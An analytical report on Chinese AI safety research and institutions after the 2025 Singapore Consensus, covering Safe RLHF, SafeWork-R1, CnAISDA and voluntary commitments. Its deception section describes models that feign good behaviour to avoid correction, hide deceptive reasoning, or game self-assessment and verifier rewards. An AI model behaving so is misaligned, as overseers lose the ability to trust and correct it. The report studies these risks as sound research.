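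The institutions have done some research with human participants. The persuasion tests measured changes in people's opinions as well as in those of other models, and Concordia compared models with human experts in biology. But neither was an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI system with people who don't. Uplift studies take longer than automated tests because researchers have to recruit participants and train or supervise them, and dangerous subjects require particular care. However, an uplift study could test whether the models' knowledge and troubleshooting skills would actually help an inexperienced person in a biology laboratory, which Chen and colleagues left open.

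## Work on trustworthy development and control after deployment

Some of the Chinese contributors were working on safer training methods before the Singapore conference. *Safe RLHF* (2023) came out 18 months earlier, and later papers credit the method to "Dai et al." This is very probably the contributor Dai Juntao, who has since published on related subjects with the alignment team at Peking University.

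### Training with a limit on harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a language model into a useful chatbot. People choose which of two answers they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

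The trouble is that a single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. A clear and complete answer to a dangerous request is helpful in one sense and harmful in another, and a rater who can only pick a favourite has to weigh the two silently. Safe RLHF uses separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harm. The first set trains a reward model, and the second trains a cost model, which predicts how harmful an answer is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later paper that builds on the method, gives the goal of the training as:

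$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

Here x is the user's request, y is the chatbot's answer, and θ is the chatbot's parameters. r is the reward model's score, c is the cost model's score, and d is the highest average harm the developer will accept.

In practice the algorithm maximises r − λ(c − d), where λ sets how heavily harm is penalised. It alternates between adjusting the chatbot and adjusting λ. When the answers are more harmful than the limit allows, λ rises and the penalty for harm grows. When they are well within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Another penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the model it started as.

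The limit applies only to the average, so a chatbot could meet it while giving a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that try to fix this, for example by requiring the limit to hold with high probability. The method is also expensive, because developers have to train the reward and cost models as well as the chatbot. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) names this as its main drawback. But other researchers were still using Safe RLHF as their starting point in 2026.

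By March 2025, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) had extended the approach to models that handle images as well as text. All this work predates the Singapore conference, so the conference can't have prompted it.

### SafeWork-R1

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model it had trained for safety and ran its first risk tests on other developers' models. The lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) lists Lu Chaochao, one of the fifteen contributors, as the project's overall technical lead.

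The laboratory further trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that handles text and images, mostly through reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every answer. Rules can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not whether a reply is safe, so the laboratory built three verifiers, models that grade other models' answers.

The laboratory trained the safety verifier on answers that people had sorted into six categories, including unnecessary refusal, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. It also added 20,000 harmless requests to the training data. For the value verifier, experts from the humanities and social sciences helped list situations in which values conflict, and the laboratory collected about 80,000 examples of good and bad responses. To penalize lucky guesses, the knowledge verifier marks down even a correct answer if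 the model gives different answers when asked the same question several times.

Training had four stages:

1. The model imitated long, worked-out reasoning, much of it from more capable models.
2. It practised general tasks, and then safety, values and general tasks together. The reward combined the verifiers' judgements with points for helpfulness, for attention to the relevant parts of an image and for setting out the reasoning before the answer.
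3. It learned to reason more briefly. The laboratory had noticed that models' reasoning was often less safe than their final answers, so on general tasks it gave a small bonus to the shorter half of the answers and a small penalty to the longer half.
4. It learned to search the web, read what it found and state how confident it was.

The fourth stage uses the same mathematics as Safe RLHF, with reliability in place of harm. The algorithm maximises accuracy while a penalty weight like λ rises whenever the model's stated confidence too rarely matches the correctness of its answers.

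The following table compares the result with the original Alibaba model and two proprietary ones. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four benchmarks | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| Values, average | 49.9 | 64.9 | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| General reasoning, average of five benchmarks | 61.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 72.6 |
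| Following instructions (IFEval) | 86.3 | 74.9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Confident but wrong answers when searching, per cent | 43 | 8 | 46 | Not reported |

The laboratory presents these figures as proof that safety and capability can grow together, as its AI-45° law requires. That seems right for reasoning, but the model lost more than 11 points on instruction following, which the laboratory describes as "no significant drop". A user who asks for an answer in a particular format would probably notice the difference. It is also unclear how much of the gain in reasoning comes from the safety work, since the second stage begins with training on general ability alone.

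The drop in confident errors is perhaps the more useful result. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than SafeWork-R1 in the search tests (49 per cent against 43), but nearly half of its answers were wrong and confident. Someone using SafeWork-R1 could have judged much better when to check an answer. This work fits the Singapore Consensus's call for research on truthfulness.

The laboratory also tested the model against attempts to talk it into breaking its rules over several turns of conversation. SafeWork-R1 gave harmless answers 90 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the original model and 81 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The safety verifier that judged these answers had also supplied rewards during training, so the model may have learned to give answers that this verifier scores well. When the laboratory's staff read part of the conversations, they found harmful content in some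 of SafeWork-R1's answers that the verifier had not scored as very harmful.

The method also worked on other models. It cut the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 62 per cent to 0.2 per cent in a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's reasoning. Scores on two tests of science and mathematics fell by about one point each, while scores on another mathematics test and two broader benchmarks, one of them for programming, rose by seven to nine points.

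SafeWork-R1 addresses several of the priorities in the Singapore Consensus, but the laboratory had set out its roadmap in December 2024, before the Consensus. The SafeWork-R1 report has 86 references, and none is to the Consensus.

### Deception

Shanghai AI Lab claims that SafeWork-R1, unlike the other models in a study with usable data from 237 participants, never used deceptive strategies. It based this claim on software that analyses the language of conversations. Such software can detect manipulative phrasing, but it would probably miss a model that withholds something in plain, polite language.

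In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Dai Juntao and his colleagues trained models to check their own reasoning for deception before answering. They were worried about models that behave well only to avoid correction while pursuing some other goal. If training punishes such a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write something more innocent while still pursuing that goal. The Singapore Consensus also warns of this risk.

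To build their training data, Ji and colleagues collected examples of a model's reasoning and had a second model comment on each one, with a risk assessment and an explanation. They then generated a safer answer based on the reasoning and the comment, and people corrected the results. A model trained on these examples writes its reasoning, then its own assessment of that reasoning, and then the answer.

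Ji and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning with two signals. One rewarded safe and helpful answers, and the other deducted points if the model's self-assessment had found deception in its reasoning. They report that self-monitoring reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8 per cent on average, compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, without making the models less accurate. Models trained on their own assessments also hid their reasoning less than models trained on the verdicts of a weaker outside judge.

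It is surprising that this works, because a model that supplies part of its own reward has an obvious way to cheat by reporting that everything is fine. The human corrections probably make cheating harder at first, but they don't rule it out over longer training or in more capable models.

The measurement depends on what counts as deception. Formally, a model deceives if the action it would choose by its own preferences differs from the one it chooses when a user gives it a goal. This definition would also cover a model that merely follows instructions. The benchmark is narrower because it also checks whether the model's reasoning is consistent with its answer.

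The paper appeared in May 2025, weeks after the conference, and is baseline work. It lists affiliations with Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Singapore Consensus lists Dai under the Beijing Academy of AI, so the paper is better evidence of Dai's interests than of the academy's.

*AI Deception* (2025), a November survey with more ties to the conference, names Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin as senior advisers and Dai and Brian Tse among its contributors and technical advisers. It defines deception by its effects, without requiring proof of intent. A system deceives if its output gives someone a belief that the system does not hold, that person acts reasonably on the belief, and the system stands to benefit. An ordinary factual error doesn't count, because the system gains nothing from it.

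The survey traces deception to three conditions: training that rewards it, the ability to plan it, and a situation that triggers it, such as a gap in supervision. To address these conditions, it proposes that developers reward honest steps as well as good results, give systems only the tools they need, add checks before risky actions and test models under pressure. It also calls for independent audits and "hardware-rooted control", which is close to the hardware-enabled mechanisms in the Singapore Consensus. Four Chinese contributors are therefore named on a second text that supports work of this kind, although an adviser to a long survey need not agree with every item in it.

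The survey is more pessimistic than Shanghai AI Laboratory. It claims that deception grows with intelligence and that nobody can remove it without damaging a model's core abilities. Ji and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey, had reduced deception without losing accuracy. Their result could be consistent with the survey's claim, because more than half of the deceptive behaviour remained. But the claim that removal is impossible goes well beyond what experiments with current models have shown.

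The survey matches the Singapore Consensus, but the International Dialogues on AI Safety are a more likely source than the Singapore conference. The survey's introduction names the dialogues and the 2023 Bletchley declaration as examples of policy documents that treat deception as a danger. Zhang, Zeng and Tse's circle was already involved in the dialogues, and the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about deception.

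Zeng Yi's programme on co-alignment, which his group published in the month of the conference, is baseline work, like Dai's. It treats external oversight as necessary but not sufficient. Zeng's group would apply that term to Safe RLHF and SafeWork-R1, in which people decide what is harmful, directly or through models they have trained, and the chatbot learns to score well by that standard. The intrinsic half of the programme, which would give a system empathy and a sense of self, is much harder to turn into a training target. In Safe RLHF, the cost model learns from raters who compare answers, and the developer sets the limit. It is not clear what a rater would compare to teach a system empathy rather than how to sound empathetic.

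### Between development and control

Two further methods in the SafeWork-R1 report operate while the model is running, which brings them close to control. In the first, the model proposes four ways to continue its answer at each step. Separate value models predict how safe, ethical and accurate the finished answer would be with each continuation. Another component weights these qualities according to the request, and the model uses the continuation with the highest score. The model therefore refuses a dangerous request from its first sentence.

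On 1,000 test requests, this raised Shanghai AI Lab's safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. The score for values rose only from 96.2 to 97.5, and accuracy on knowledge questions from 49.2 to 54.3 per cent. The laboratory says this is because safe answers to a dangerous request tend to look alike, while good answers to a knowledge question can take many forms and are harder to recognise halfway through. The laboratory used its own test requests, and its verifiers again supplied the safety score.

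The second method lets a user edit the model's reasoning directly. The model then answers again, using the corrected reasoning as a hint. One such correction led to the right answer on 97.1 per cent of the school science questions that the model had first got wrong, compared with 94.3 per cent when users explained the mistake in conversation. The gain is small, and the method depends on the user spotting the error, so it would be little help with a system that knows far more than its user.

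Whether such methods are control or development depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The Singapore Consensus says as much about filters. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of development if it belongs to the system, and a form of control if the system is only the language model behind it. (The caption that makes this point assigns the filter to the wrong area numbers.)

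Much of the control chapter is about something else, namely keeping track of systems once many people use them. It asks for ways to:

- recognise users who repeatedly seek harmful help, without blocking researchers who test a model's weaknesses;
- mark AI-generated text, images and sound, or detect them without a mark;
- establish which model a modified copy came from;
- let a website verify the identity of an AI agent;
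- record what agents do, so that others can investigate when something goes wrong.

Neither SafeWork-R1 nor the self-monitoring work deals with any of these. Others at the contributors' institutions may have studied them. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are large, and a specialist in watermarking or network security there might have no connection with the people who went to Singapore.

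The contributors returned to agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which Bengio and colleagues published with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was a writing coordinator for the edition, and Oskar Galeev, also of Concordia AI, was one of its three lead writers. The companion report has ten principles, including that an agent should have only the permissions it needs and a traceable identity, and that people should be able to audit its actions and interrupt it. For each principle, the writers describe the rules in places such as China, the United States, Singapore and the EU, and technical measures that companies already take. They found some of these measures fairly mature and others, especially for groups of interacting agents, still at the research stage.

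The companion report shows the clearest continuity with the April 2025 meeting, because it accompanied the next edition of the same document. That also makes it weak evidence that the April 2025 meeting changed what Chinese institutions do on their own. The report also collects existing practices rather than testing new ones.

### Does development attract more work?

One would expect more research on development than on control. A university can train an open-weight model and test it on public benchmarks. Researchers need records from a service with many users to study how people misuse a chatbot or how agents behave on the internet, and companies usually keep those records private. Large Chinese AI companies have such records, but the Singapore Consensus lists no contributors from DeepSeek, Alibaba or their Chinese competitors.

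Concordia AI's newsletter for January to March 2025 describes seven technical safety papers by researchers in China that its editors found noteworthy. Sorted by the headings of the Singapore Consensus, three papers belong to development, three to control and one to risk assessment.

The development papers cover teaching a model to tell legitimate chemistry questions from dangerous ones, the internal signals behind refusals, and separating safe from harmful content inside a model. Two of the control papers are about supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The third, which could also count as development work, uses parts of a model that react to unsafe requests as an early warning.

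Only three of the seven papers, one in each area, have authors at institutions that supplied contributors. The development paper, *X-Boundary*, comes mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The risk assessment paper is Tsinghua's study of catastrophic decisions. The control paper, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu, is about recursive self-critique. In this method, people judge a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, because this is often easier than judging the answer itself. The researchers found that people did this fairly well, but current models struggled to do it with their own work.

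Seven papers chosen by editors are far too few to settle the question, and all of them predate the conference. A comparison would need every safety paper from the contributors' institutions before and after April 2025, sorted by someone who doesn't know the dates. Even that comparison would miss most work inside companies, and it would give SafeWork-R1, which more than a hundred people worked on, the same weight as a paper by three.

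### Safeguards for open-weight models

Open-weight models are a hard case for both areas. The 2025 Singapore Consensus described their existing safeguards as weak. Attackers can write requests designed to get past the safeguards, or they can change the model itself, for example by training it further. The Consensus called for research on both kinds of attack and added that resistance to tampering might also help closed models withstand unforeseen attacks.

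SafeWork-R1's tests cover only the first kind of attack. The laboratory did not check how much of the model's safety would remain if someone else retrained it, so the model's score of 90 per cent in long conversations applies only to the version the laboratory trained. *X-Boundary* likewise presents a defence against harmful conversations.

According to the SafeWork-R1 report, the researchers noticed while designing the training that models tended to forget safe behaviour when later trained on more complex tasks. The laboratory solved this by teaching general ability first and repeating it alongside safety. A developer can choose this order before releasing a model but cannot control how others train it afterwards. A hospital or software company that adapts an open-weight model to its own work could therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

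The value models that choose between continuations have a similar limit. They run next to the main model, so they protect users of a service that includes them but can't protect anyone from a copy that runs without them.

By July 2026, the contributors to the new edition considered the problem more urgent. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. They still described the safeguards as relatively easy to remove, and considered careful filtering of the training data the hardest to undo after release. A model that has never seen a dangerous procedure can't simply revert to earlier behavior. However, filtering has to happen during a model's initial training, and SafeWork-R1 began with a finished model from Alibaba, so all four stages of its own training came too late for this safeguard.

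In their framework for open-weight models, Brian Tse and his co-authors recommend tampering tests, which deal with retraining directly. Developers can use these tests to find out how weak a model's safeguards are, but not to strengthen them. For that, the 2026 Consensus calls for methods that remove dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that further training can't easily restore it, and lists them as work still to be done.

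Tracing a model after release is another option. If researchers can tell which model a harmful copy came from, they can at least study how it spread and warn others. The 2025 Singapore Consensus noted that researchers still had to establish how well a model's identifying marks survive further training. The 2026 edition also calls for research on how society can withstand misuse that safeguards and tracing fail to prevent.

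## Commitments, organisations and release practice

Publications alone don't show whether the contributors' institutions changed their behaviour, because a laboratory can publish risk thresholds and never hold back a model. Better evidence would come from the organisations they joined, the commitments they made, their checks before releasing models, and their joint work with foreign partners. The best-known new organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), started about ten weeks before the Singapore conference, so it can't be a result of the conference.

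### How CnAISDA came about

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, and report that some of China's leading AI experts wanted their own AI safety institute after Britain and the United States founded theirs in late 2023. At the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to Max Tegmark, who later helped to plan the Singapore meeting. Several groups then competed to become that institute. Zeng Yi announced a Chinese AI safety network that month and later led a municipal institute in Beijing.

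In the end, the role went to a coalition. CnAISDA held its launch event on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, as Tsinghua I-AIIG (the university's Institute for AI International Governance) reported in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). It has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation;
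- three research laboratories, namely the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI;
- two bodies under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

Thirteen of the fifteen Chinese contributors to the Singapore Consensus worked at these institutions, if one counts the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two were from Concordia AI, which is not a member. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, noted in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that Zeng's municipal institute is not a member either.

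DigiChina found that the association's website lists ten experts but no director. The ten include three of the contributors (Xue Lan, Zeng and Xu Wei), as well as Andrew Yao and Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen. The association's main public spokesperson is Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA has no known power to demand access to a model or delay a release. Some of its members test models, but they were already doing so before they joined.

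### Why the government backed it

Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions of AI. They point out that the association represents China abroad and imposes no requirements on Chinese developers. A government worried mostly about its own companies' models would have had more reason to create a testing body. China's leaders were also promoting AI as a source of economic growth. The association's name reflects both aims, as it puts safety first in English and development first in Chinese.

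There was also a practical reason. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024, China was not among its ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina thought China was excluded at least partly because it had no such institute, but said the organisers might also have wanted to keep China out. CnAISDA gave China an institute but could do nothing about any wish to exclude the country.

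The argument is plausible, but it relies on inferring a motive from the association's design. The government's support is better established. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, publicly confirmed it. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, he was the first official to do so. Singer and colleagues had suggested the commission as a possible sponsor a month earlier, and Huo's appearance is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

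IAPS, an American research organisation, reported in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that China sent a smaller delegation to the next summit, in India in February 2026, than it had to Paris, and that its speeches mostly repeated old positions. This counts slightly against the study's argument, because the summit should have been a good occasion to use the association if the government mainly wanted a seat at such events. It counts only slightly because the summit's timing may explain what IAPS observed.

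### A route to policymakers

Singer and colleagues point out that a government can support an association for its diplomatic value and still end up listening to its experts. They describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders, and Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. They think CnAISDA gives more standing in China to people who have long worried about catastrophic risks.

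An April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, has been cited as evidence of CnAISDA's possible influence. The official summary shows that party leaders were worried about AI, but not that CnAISDA caused their concern. It warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the expert who briefed the officials, Zheng Nanning, was from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member, and party leaders had already called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024, before the association existed.

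TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, offers a clearer route. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen chairs its AI safety working group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs. CnAISDA's website lists both as experts. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The chair of such a group, unlike a conference speaker, can help decide which tests Chinese developers will be expected to run. Zhou may well owe the post to his laboratory's work rather than to CnAISDA. Another vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the group also has to accommodate the state's own idea of security.

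The Chinese idea of AI safety is broader than the one in the Singapore Consensus. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese rules on generative AI have largely aimed to prevent politically sensitive output. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's political goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the official view of AI safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This is a good reason not to count every Chinese measure labelled "safety" as a step towards the Consensus. The objection is weaker for work on biological weapons or loss of control, which a one-party state and a democracy have similar reasons to worry about.

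New national rules are also weak evidence of what the contributors' institutions did, because the state was moving towards such rules before anyone met in Singapore. The first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework dates from September 2024, and by January 2025 the committee was planning standards on loss of control. A month later the government added AI risks to its national emergency plan. China has since added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported, and in September 2026 TC260 had a third version of its framework.

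### CnAISDA's output

At its launch in Paris, CnAISDA presented an initiative with six proposals, including sharing safety practices, spending more on safety research and helping countries with less AI expertise. The English text calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls only for early warning of such systems, without mentioning thresholds. Both versions call for scientific agreement on red lines, but the English reads as a more definite proposal.

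Five months later, the association organised the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference. Speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Yao and Xue. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The plenary also produced the association's most concrete result, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies.

Its next documented event of that kind was a closed-door dialogue on 18 July 2026, at the following World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States and Singapore. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Yao presented Tsinghua's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion"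 as risks. Xue spoke about measuring national AI capability and Xu Wei about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for rating how mature safety capabilities are.

The dialogue was more technical than the launch in Paris. Tsinghua I-AIIG writes that CnAISDA will continue to advance research on safety evaluation, which sounds like a wider role than diplomacy. However, the work presented came from its members, so the association may still be mainly a place for them to show their own projects. A web search for its name finds no later event, but the association has had several names, and the search would miss news coverage that used another one.

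### The commitments of July 2025

The voluntary commitments began outside the association. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed six commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. CAICT then asked the companies for details, such as how they organised their safety teams and which data they used for tests.

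CnAISDA's members launched the revised version on 26 July 2025, with representatives of Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory taking part. Secrss, a Chinese security news site, reprinted the full text in Chinese and English. Companies promise to:

- appoint someone responsible for safety and set risk baselines;
- have experts attack a model to find its weaknesses before each release or update;
- protect training data and users' data;
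- secure their computer systems and prepare for incidents;
- disclose a model's abilities, limits and possible risks;
- study frontier risks and prevent misuse in dangerous fields;
- share experience of assessing and reducing risks with other countries.

The last promise is new. It fits the Singapore Consensus's areas of mutual interest, but the text doesn't mention the Consensus, and the Paris initiative had already called for sharing good practice. The sixth promise now includes the wording on misuse and no longer refers to AI agents and robots.

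Some promises are much less specific than a risk threshold. A company chooses its own baseline, described as "realistic" in the English text, and doesn't have to stop at any particular level of risk. The tests are meant to focus on general reasoning and on uses such as education, medicine and finance. A company could follow this guidance without testing whether its model helps with a biological attack, although the sixth promise gives it a reason to test for that. The text invites oversight from all stakeholders but gives outside evaluators no right to examine a model.

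It is also unclear who signed. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original 17. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers as the Carnegie study, reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The total of 22 probably includes companies that signed only the first version.

CAICT published summaries of 43 practices that companies use to meet their commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company. CAICT planned to follow up with testing and more disclosure. Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to launch the commitments, but they are written for companies. Helping to launch them doesn't show that the laboratory applies them to its own models.

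### Release practice at two laboratories

SafeWork-R1, the model that Shanghai AI Laboratory trained for safety, is a good test of the laboratory's own practice. The laboratory presented it in July 2025 as part of the same programme as its risk management framework. Lu Chaochao, listed by the Singapore Conference on AI as the laboratory's lead for safe AI, led the technical work. Lu was probably the person at the laboratory best placed to turn the Singapore discussions into a release procedure.

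The framework requires developers to determine a model's risk zone, but the laboratory's tests that month left out its own models, so they don't place SafeWork-R1 in any zone. SafeWork-R1's reported safety scores don't place it in one either, because they mostly measure how often the model gave harmless answers, not what it could do for someone who bypassed its refusals.

The risk was probably modest, because SafeWork-R1 started from an Alibaba model that anyone could already download and was only moderately better than that model at general reasoning. Someone planning an attack would have gained little by switching from the Alibaba model, unless the extra training had helped much more in a dangerous field than in general. A short test against the original model could have checked this. It would also have shown other developers how to apply the framework to a release.

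The laboratory disclosed that its own verifier had missed some harmful answers, which is the kind of openness about limits called for in the July commitments. Outside review would go further, because readers still have to rely on the laboratory for a result that an outside team could have checked with its own questions.

Much less is known about releases by the Beijing Academy of AI. Singer and colleagues name it among the CnAISDA members that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, but add that the quality and nature of such evaluations are sometimes unclear. Experience with testing is not evidence that the academy tests its own models for dangerous capabilities before release, or that it would hold a model back. There is no good reason to assume that its practice is poor, but settling the question would require the technical reports for its models since mid-2025.

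Some Chinese companies have changed how they work. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyberattacks in the Kimi models. None of these companies was listed as a contributor to the Singapore Consensus. Stronger models, regulators or customers may have influenced their decisions, which are not evidence of how universities or state laboratories work.

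### Cooperation with foreign institutions

The Singapore Consensus expressed the hope that rivals would share some safety work. Joint testing has at least one precedent, since Singer and colleagues mention that Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on red-teaming. This cooperation very probably began before the Consensus, because their study came out less than six weeks after it. Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of British testing software in July 2025 is a looser connection, because the software is open source, which the laboratory could use without any agreement.

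A larger arrangement would let a developer test a model once and have several countries accept the result. A governance plan issued at the 2025 World AI Conference called for shared platforms for this purpose but did not say who would build them. Zhou proposed exploring mutual recognition of test results in March 2026, and participants in CnAISDA's dialogue discussed mutual recognition of standards that July. The idea was still being discussed a year after the plan, which suggests that no general arrangement existed yet.

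American policy makes joint testing harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which stops organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact is still allowed, but the line between technical discussion and technology transfer is not entirely clear, so a cautious American laboratory may stay away. A lack of joint tests between the academy and American institutions would therefore be weak evidence that the academy did not want them.

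The July commitments are a weak basis for sharing incident reports. Each company commits to prepare for incidents in its own systems and to improve its procedures afterwards, but makes no commitment to tell competitors or foreign institutes what went wrong. During the 2025 World AI Conference, two Tsinghua institutes and Concordia AI held a workshop with Carnegie and Oxford groups on early warning and crisis coordination under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The rule makes frank discussion easier, but a workshop falls far short of a system in which companies regularly exchange reports.

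Writing together is easier, and there is better evidence of it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for which Sören Mindermann, a writing coordinator of the 2025 Singapore Consensus, was scientific adviser to the chair. Ng had already been on the writing team for the previous edition, but the working relationship continued after the conference, and Ng's later work on the 2026 Singapore Consensus extended it.

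Concordia AI also kept up its contacts in Singapore, where it has an office. It published a report on the country's AI safety work in July 2025 and presented it at an event there, according to its page *AI Governance in Singapore*. Ng moderated a panel with Brian Tse and Vanessa Wilfred, an IMDA official from the founding team of Singapore's AI safety institute. All three had contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

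CnAISDA's contacts are similar. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026) reports that CnAISDA experts attended a meeting with the Safe AI Forum at Tsinghua in March 2026. A month later the forum co-organised the London dialogue at which Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement with Bengio and Stuart Russell. These meetings help people stay in touch and agree on texts, but none required an institution to give a foreign evaluator access to an unreleased model.

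### Whom the assessments cover

Outside checks on Chinese AI mostly concern companies. CAICT runs safety assessments that Chinese companies can register for, described in the ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If only companies that expect to do well register, the results will make the industry look safer than it is. CAICT is also a member of CnAISDA and manages the voluntary commitments, so it isn't a fully independent judge of whether companies keep them.

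AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, had signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments but had not fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too. Signatories to the commitments, first agreed in Seoul in 2024, pledge to publish risk thresholds and explain what they will do when a model reaches them. The assessment may now be out of date for Zhipu, which has since worked with Concordia AI on the framework for open-weight models.

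Neither assessment can be used to grade the fifteen contributors' institutions. Tsinghua did not sign the Seoul commitments, and a low score for MiniMax is not evidence of how Shanghai AI Laboratory releases a model. These institutions do much of the testing themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI rate other developers' models, and Zeng's institute in Beijing appears to evaluate Chinese models as well. This work gives them expertise and perhaps some influence over companies, but an evaluator from outside the group would have to judge their own releases.
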